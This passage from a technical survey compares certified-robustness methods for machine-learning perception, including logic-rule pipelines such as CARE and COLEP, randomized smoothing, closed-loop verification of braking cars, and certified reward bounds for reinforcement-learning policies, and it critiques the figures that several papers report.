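Yang and colleagues stress a more dramatic result at the lowest noise level, $\sigma=0.12$, where the single model certifies no pictures against a change of 1.00 and the pipeline certifies 24.2%. That figure is hard to reconcile with the smoothing bound. A change of 1.00 is more than eight times $\sigma$, so even a sensor's smoothed probability of 0.9999 could fall to about two in a million. Every sensor's range then stretches from almost 0 to almost 1 whatever the picture shows, and one could hardly distinguish one sign from another by calculating correctly from such ranges. The comparison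 at each method's best noise level is more reliable.

The paper's appendices cover four more image datasets, including PrimateNet, a collection of primate pictures taken from ImageNet. Yang and colleagues report that the rules significantly raised certified robustness on these too.

Another experiment extracts facts from 4,810 financial news articles about nine companies. Three kinds of sensor, built on the language model BERT, extract a share's price on a given day, the percentage change in that price and whether it rose. The rules require these facts to be consistent, so if the price is 100 on one day and 102 on the next, the change must be a rise of 2%.

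Yang and colleagues knew of no good way to certify the sensors on text, so they assumed a limit on how much each sensor's output could change and tested only the reasoning step. The certificate here therefore does not cover changes to the text itself.

| Assumed change in the sensors' outputs | Certified accuracy without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 94.7% | 100.0% |
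| 0.9 | 38.4% | 58.8% |

The scale of these changes is unclear. The paper describes them as changes in the sensors' confidence and counts an answer as certified if its lowest possible probability is above one half. But lowering a probability by 0.5 leaves at most one half, so the method without rules should have scored zero in the second and third rows. Both methods presumably used the same scale, so the rules seem to help, but the sizes in the first column are a poor guide to how strong an attack the system could withstand.

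### Is one model a fair comparison?

A pipeline with 25 sensors has more networks than a single classifier, and it trains on images with extra labels, such as which signs are round. Either difference could raise certified accuracy even without the logic. A fair test would give the competing methods the same number of networks and the same labels.

*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to such a test. Its baselines include an ensemble of several networks for the same task and a multi-task network, which learns the extra facts alongside the main task but has no rules.

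Their main dataset, Animals with Attributes 2, covers 50 kinds of animal. Each kind comes with a list of 85 attributes, such as "furry" or "has a tail", and a family tree adds 28 groups such as big cats. That makes 163 statements and 1,590 rules. The results are for 500 test pictures with $\sigma=1.00$:

| Method | Certified accuracy, no change | Certified accuracy, change of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Single smoothed network | 59.6% | 22.8% |
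| Ensemble | 62.2% | 26.8% |
| Multi-task network | 51.6% | 34.0% |
| Best single-network training method | 54.0% | 36.0% |
| CARE, 10 knowledge sensors | 67.6% | 29.2% |
| CARE, 50 knowledge sensors | 81.8% | 49.0% |
| CARE, all knowledge sensors | 87.0% | 61.8% |

The ensemble and the multi-task network perform far worse than the full system, so neither more networks nor more labels can explain its lead here. The number of rules matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues write that CARE beats the baselines with only ten knowledge sensors, but at this noise level and size of change, CARE with ten sensors beats only the single smoothed network and the ensemble.

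Most of the lead is already present without an attack. Noise with $\sigma=1.00$ hides much of the image, and a single network identifies only 59.6% of the animals correctly. Dozens of attribute sensors can still identify the animal because their errors partly cancel out. A change of 2.0 spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels alters each colour value by only about 1.3 steps out of 256, so the added noise degrades the picture far more than the attack it protects against.

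The gains vary more on the other datasets. Word50 involves reading distorted images of 50 known five-letter words, and the letters in any three positions are enough to identify the word. With this much redundancy, certified accuracy at a change of 0.5 rises from 24.8% for the best baseline to 73.6%. For road signs at a change of 0.4, it rises only from 83.3% to 84.4%, since a single network already recognises almost every unaltered sign.

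For detecting malicious PDF files, the size of a change is the number of file features the attacker alters. Zhang and colleagues highlight a rise from 22.6% to 54.5% at seven altered features. However, the 22.6% is the ensemble's result, and the multi-task network reached 53.8%, so nearly all the improvement on this task came from the extra labels.

Under real attacks that made changes of size 3.0 to the animal pictures, the full system kept 68.6% accuracy and the best baseline kept 31.6%. The attacker targeted only the main classifier, and an image that fools one sensor rarely fools the others, which explains part of the result. An attacker who targeted the whole pipeline could do more damage, up to the limit that the certificate sets.

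### Smoothing the whole pipeline

CARE also avoids the #P-hard calculation. Summing the weights of $10^{49}$ worlds is infeasible, so CARE uses a *graph convolutional network* to approximate the Markov logic network. The graph has one node for each statement and an edge between statements that share a rule. The running time grows linearly with the number of edges.

Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the graph network so that its output probabilities come close to those of the Markov logic network and match the correct labels. The second keeps the graph network fixed and adjusts the weights of the rules.

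The certificate does not depend on how good the imitation is. Zhang and colleagues treat the sensors and the graph network together as one classifier, run it on noisy copies of the picture and take the most common answer. If that answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no change smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and $\sigma=1.00$, the certified radius is 1.28. The calculation doesn't have to assume that every sensor takes its worst value at once, because it measures how the complete pipeline behaves under noise.

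The proof in Yang and colleagues' pipeline uses the rules directly, so a reader can check how a limit on "animal" restricts "cat", whereas CARE uses the rules to train a network. CARE's proof would be equally valid if the network had not learned them. The rules help only if they make the network's answers more consistent under noise, which the animal results suggest they do.

The method takes a lot of computation. To certify one animal picture, the main classifier and the 85 attribute sensors each had to process 10,000 noisy copies of it, which adds up to at least 860,000 network runs.

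### Certifying a set of answers

A pipeline can also return several candidate answers when the evidence is inconclusive. *COLEP* (2024) combines rules with conformal prediction to produce a *prediction set*, a list of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. It encodes the rules in *probabilistic circuits*, which are networks of additions and multiplications that compute probabilities exactly in time proportional to their size. The circuit for a complicated set of rules can be very large, so the computation can still be slow.

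An ordinary prediction set, like the conformal bounds on perception error, loses its guarantee when new inputs differ from the calibration data, as they do after an attack. *COLEP* computes lower and upper bounds on each label's probability after reasoning, for any change to the input up to size $\delta$. It then uses these bounds to build a larger, certified set.

As a simplified example, suppose calibration gives the rule "include every label with a probability of at least 0.3". In the earlier example with smoothed outputs of 0.25 for "cat" and 0.05 for "animal", the probability of "cat" after reasoning is 0.03, so the ordinary set leaves it out. But the picture may have been altered, and the probability for the original could have been as high as 0.33, so the certified set includes "cat". The certified set contains every label that the set for the original picture would have contained,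 so it is at least as likely as that set to include the correct label.

The drawback is a larger set of answers. The rule allows a threshold of 0.35 to exclude "cat", which would otherwise have an upper bound of 0.63 and stay in the set for any threshold up to that value.

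## How do the two kinds of analysis differ, and can they be combined?

An engineer could apply temporal-logic analysis and robustness certification to the same camera and network, but would learn different things from each. The table compares the two for a braking car.

| | Temporal-logic analysis | Certification with domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| What is judged | A whole run of the car | One prediction about one picture |
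| What varies | Starting states, scenes and inputs over time | The colour values of that picture, up to a fixed size of change |
| What logic does | States the requirement | Supplies evidence that can change the prediction |
| Is the system altered? | Usually not | Yes, with added noise and a reasoning step |
| What a positive result means | A falsifier has found a violating run, or a verifier has proved that the model has none | No change up to the certified size alters the prediction |

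Smoothing alters the network, and the resulting certificate applies only to the smoothed version. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) trains policies that steer several agents to their goals. When there was no attack, smoothing any of these policies lowered the success rate to about 65%. The paper therefore recommends deploying the unsmoothed policy, which has no certificate, and using the smoothed policy's certificate only as a check on training.

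### Does temporal analysis use domain knowledge?

In an early version of their pipeline paper, *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (2020), Yang, Zhao and colleagues cite the braking study by Dreossi and colleagues as another line of work on complete systems. They object that such work contains "no domain knowledge enhanced robustness that can be improved or certified". Both groups call their subject "end-to-end", but Yang and Zhao's group means up to the final prediction, while Dreossi's group means up to the motion of the car.

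The remark is correct about the method it cites. Falsification searches for failures but does not certify that there are none. The braking study also has no rule that corrects the classifier's answers, so if AlexNet missed a car in the middle of the road before the analysis, it would still miss it afterwards.

The remark is too broad as a judgement on temporal analysis in general. Closed-loop proofs do certify something. Temporal analysis also uses another kind of knowledge, built into its models of the car and the scene. In the braking study, the simulator contains the physics of braking and the range of the radar, and the scene generator determines where a car can appear in the picture. This knowledge allowed Dreossi and colleagues to separate harmless misreadings from those that cause a crash. A rule such as "a stop sign is an octagon" can show that a network is wrong, but not whether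 the error is dangerous.

Counterexamples can also help improve the network. Dreossi and colleagues suggest, as future work, using them to identify which scenes the training data lacks and how to adjust the learning algorithm. In the later taxiing study, retraining on failures gave mixed results. Any such improvement is empirical, because retraining does not give the new network a certificate.

### Both analyses on one braking car

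Suppose a car approaches an obstacle for just under eight seconds while its camera takes 30 pictures a second, 238 in all. A smoothed classifier labels each picture "obstacle" or "clear". The car may crash even if every label is certified to stay the same under any change to its picture of size 0.25 or less.

One reason is that the network may have misread the unaltered picture. Yang, Zhao and colleagues distinguish the *certified ratio*, which is the share of predictions that no permitted change to the picture can alter, from the share that is also correct. In one experiment with primate pictures, these were 95.0% and 85.0%. (The gap is suspiciously large, because a certified wrong answer is also wrong on the unaltered picture, and the paper reports only 3.9% errors there.) Test pictures come with correct labels, so a developer can leave the wrong predictions out of the count. Pictures taken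 on the road have no such labels, so a certificate shows only that the answer is stable. If the network wrongly reports "clear" throughout the approach, all 238 certificates can still be valid.

Correct labels do not guarantee safety either, because the controller may brake too late. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) likewise argues that finding a vision module's failures in isolation does not show whether the closed loop is safe.

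The certificates can also be wrong, because smoothing estimates probabilities from a sample of noisy copies. If each certificate is wrong with probability at most 0.001, the *union bound* adds these probabilities to limit the chance that at least one is wrong:

$$238\times 0.001=0.238$$

This bound is about 24%, and it holds however the errors are related. If they are independent, the chance is at most 21%. Bringing the total down to 0.1% requires each certificate to have at most about a 4 in a million chance of being wrong. With 10,000 noisy copies per picture, this stricter limit lowers the largest certifiable change only from about 3.2 to 3.0 times the noise level. The computation required is a much bigger drawback, since certifying eight seconds of driving takes 2.38 million network runs.

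A closed-loop proof has the opposite gap, because it covers only the pictures that its model can produce. In the colour braking benchmark, for example, the model allows the height of the sun to vary but does not allow an attacker to alter single pixels. To cover such attacks, the verifier must include them in its input set. For a grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels, that adds 1,024 variables at every step, which can make the bounds much looser.

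*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) includes an attacker in the control loop. It combines certified bounds on a neural-network controller with an *invariant set*, a set of states that the system cannot leave even if the attacker alters the controller's input at every step. The paper also describes an attack that exposed a weakness that exhaustive random simulation had missed.

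### Certified ranges as sensor error

A certificate can provide part of the bound on sensor error that a closed-loop proof needs. The car in the earlier example, which brakes at an estimated distance of 20 metres, stays more than 5 metres from the obstacle as long as no estimate is off by more than 4 metres. Suppose its network is off by at most 2.5 metres on unaltered pictures, and a certificate shows that an attack of size 0.25 can move the estimate by at most 1 metre. The total error is then at most 3.5 metres, so the car is safe even if the attacker alters every picture. If the attack could move the estimate by 2 metres, the total could reach 4.5 metres and the proof would fail. The 2.5-metre figure must come from measurements, because the certificate only limits the error that the attack adds.

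Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, built a steering system on this principle and call it the first of its kind. A network estimates *cornering stiffness*, a measure of the tyres' sideways grip, from a picture of the road. The program runs the network on noisy copies of the picture and takes the median estimate. If an attack alters the picture by as much as the noise level, the median for the unaltered picture must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the estimates for the altered one. The controller receives a range of possible stiffness values and chooses a speed and steering that keep the car stable for all of them. A stronger attack widens the range, so the car drives more slowly.

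The range also has to allow for the network's ordinary error. The paper takes the wider of the two ranges instead of adding the errors. This is enough if the program computes the range from the unaltered picture, but a car under attack has only the altered picture, so it would have to add the errors.

Another version of the system classifies the weather and uses knowledge about driving to enlarge the certificate. If the correct label is "heavy rain", a mistaken "snow" only makes the car more cautious, so the certificate needs to rule out only unsafe labels. Suppose 60% of the noisy copies get the label "heavy rain", 35% "snow" and 5% "light rain". An ordinary certificate compares the two most common labels and covers changes up to 0.32 times the noise level. If "snow" counts as safe, the certificate compares "heavy rain" with "light rain" instead and covers changes up to 0.95 times the noise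 level.

Yang, Kim and colleagues tested both versions on one set of simulated driving images and two sets of real ones. With the weather classifier, an attack that made the road seem to have more grip reduced accuracy on the simulated images from 98.6% to 0%. The paper's measure of instability rose from 0 to 200, and smoothing reduced it to 6.4. On the real images, smoothing reduced instability from 37.5 to 19.0 in one set and from 61.5 to 6.8 in the other. With the direct estimate of grip, smoothing reduced instability from 200 to 0 in all three sets.

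Some instability remained when the weather classifier was used, so its certificates cannot have covered every attacked picture. The paper gives the attack size as 255 and the certified sizes as roughly 0.6 to 2.3 but does not relate the two scales. The pictures also came from fixed collections, so the car's motion did not determine what the camera saw next. The underlying theorem guarantees that the car's deviation from its ideal behaviour always stays below some constant. An engineer would still have to show that this constant is small enough to keep the car in its lane.

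In their rover study, Lin and colleagues use certified ranges for the controller in a reachability calculation. These ranges are a network verifier's bounds on the steering commands, while the perception errors have no certificate. They used the results to calculate how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, and built a rule that switches on the headlights before that time runs out.

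*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) divides the image into objects, bounds how each object's pixels change as the object moves, and combines these into bounds on the whole image. It then carries those bounds through the network and the dynamics. It tests this method on three simple control tasks, including balancing a pole. The bounds cover the movement of known objects rather than arbitrary tampering with pixels.

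Using a measured error bound in a proof can be circular. The bound is reliable only near the states where engineers collected data, and perception errors can push the system away from those states. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) addresses this by limiting both effects together. In simplified form, suppose the error at distance $r$ from the data is at most $e_0+Lr$, and the controller turns an error $e$ into a deviation of at most $Ke$. Then

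$$r\le K(e_0+Lr),\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\le\frac{Ke_0}{1-KL}\quad\text{if } KL<1$$

If $KL$ is 1 or more, each increase in error can cause a deviation that increases the error further, and the argument gives no bound. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) trains the controller and its safety certificate together for given error bounds, and collects more camera data if the training fails. One of its three test systems ran in the CARLA driving simulator with a learned perception module.

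### Certificates for whole runs

Some certificates for learned *policies*, the rules by which trained controllers choose actions, cover a whole run, including how one altered picture affects the later ones. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies that an attack cannot change the action at a given moment, and that the total *reward* of a run, the score used in training, stays above a lower bound. The certificate for a single action has the same limitation as one for a single picture, since an unchanged action may still be wrong.

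One method for bounding the reward searches a tree of possible runs. At each state, certificates determine which actions an attack of a given size could cause. The program simulates each of these actions and repeats the process at the resulting states. The lowest total reward in the tree is the certified lower bound.

The earlier car with one-second steps, whose radar takes over within 11 metres of the obstacle, shows how this works. If an attacker can change any label, there are six possible runs:

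| Picture at 30.5 m | Picture at 20.5 m | Picture at 13.5 m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| detected | detected | detected | stops at 8.5 m |
| detected | detected | missed | stops at 5.5 m |
| detected | missed | detected | stops at 2.5 m |
| detected | missed | missed | collision |
| missed | detected | not taken | stops at 3.5 m |
| missed | missed | not taken | stops at 0.5 m |

Certifying that the picture at 20.5 metres is labelled correctly is enough to rule out the only collision, and so is certifying the picture at 13.5 metres. The car then avoids crashing even if it misreads the other pictures. Certifying only the first picture would not help, because the car already labels that picture correctly in the run that ends in the collision. Ruling out the collision this way requires both a certificate and the model of the car.

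A temporal-logic property can also be written as a reward. If a run scores −1 when the distance first falls to 5 metres and 0 otherwise, a certified lower bound of 0 on the score proves "the distance is always above 5 metres" up to the time limit. The tree search assumes a deterministic environment, in which each action has one possible result. For 238 pictures, the tree can contain up to $2^{238}$ runs.

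Another method in *CROP* adds noise to every observation and treats the whole run as one function. If an attacker can change each of $H$ observations by at most $\epsilon$, the $p$-th percentile of the reward under attack is at least the $p'$-th percentile with noise alone, where

$$p'=\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\epsilon\sqrt H}{\sigma}\Big)$$

If each of 238 pictures is changed by a tenth of the noise level, $p'$ is 6% when $p$ is 50%. The median reward under attack is therefore at least as high as the 6th percentile without an attack. If the changes are a quarter of the noise level, $p'$ falls to about 0.006%, and estimating that percentile would take tens of thousands of runs. Wu and colleagues certify only rewards, but the formula for $p'$ does not depend on how the reward is computed, so an engineer could replace the reward with the robustness value of an STL formula.

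They tested nine training methods on two Atari games, a pole-balancing task and a driving task. Over a wide range of attack sizes, the bound from the tree search equalled the reward that remained under real attacks, so it could not have been any higher. The results depended heavily on the task. In Pong, the tree search could certify a useful reward only against small changes.

Later work often limits the total change over a run, as in *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025):

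$$\sqrt{\|\delta_0\|_2^2+\|\delta_1\|_2^2+\dots+\|\delta_{T-1}\|_2^2}\le\tau$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the change at step $t$. If an attacker spreads a total of 0.25 evenly over 238 pictures, each picture changes by only 0.016. A certificate that covers a total change of 0.25 over a whole run is therefore much weaker than one that covers a change of 0.25 in every picture.

A bound on the average reward can also conceal rare disasters. If a car scores 100 for a safe stop and 0 for a crash, a policy that crashes in 1% of runs still averages 99. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, instead certify a lower bound on

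$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

where $R$ is the total reward and a negative $\beta$ gives more weight to bad runs. With $\beta=-0.1$, the same policy scores 46. In their experiments on standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, training policies to avoid risk generally raised the certified bounds, especially against larger attacks. Too much risk aversion lowered the bounds again because the policies became overly cautious.

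*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) comes closer to an "always" formula because it certifies that a policy does not violate its safety constraints. It argues that a policy should maximise reward under normal conditions, and that robustness to attack matters mainly for safety. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) varies the probabilities of observations instead of the observations themselves. It finds how far these probabilities can move from their assumed values before the policy's expected value could fall below a threshold. For a braking car, this analysis could show how much the detector's error rates could rise before the car no longer met its target.

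### Temporal rules as domain knowledge

Hekmatnejad and colleagues' program reported violations of a rule about time: an object should not vanish between two pictures unless something hides it. A sensing-reasoning pipeline could also use this rule as evidence to correct a label.

Suppose a detector gives an obstacle a probability of 0.95 in one picture, and an attacker lowers it to 0.3 in the next. A rule gives "present, then absent" a weight of −3 (a factor of about 0.05), as in the cat example. The probability that the obstacle is present in the second picture then rises to

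$$\frac{0.285+0.015}{0.285+0.033+0.015+0.035}\approx 0.81$$

The terms in the denominator stand for an obstacle in both pictures, only in the first, only in the second, and in neither. If the attacker lowers both outputs to 0.3, the result is 0.37 and the rule does not correct the label. The rule can also prolong a false alarm. If the obstacle detected in the first picture was not real, the pipeline still gives it a probability of 0.81 in the second, and the car may brake unnecessarily.

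The stock-news experiment by Yang, Zhao and colleagues uses such rules to link a share's prices on consecutive days to the reported change. Even without an attack, the rules raised the accuracy of the extracted prices from 91.3% to 100%. The experiment has no closed loop, because the program's answer does not affect the next day's price. In a car's closed loop, even a certified correction does not prove that the car stops. An engineer could use the corrected, certified labels to remove branches from a tree of runs like the one above, and then check the temporal-logic formula on the remaining runs.
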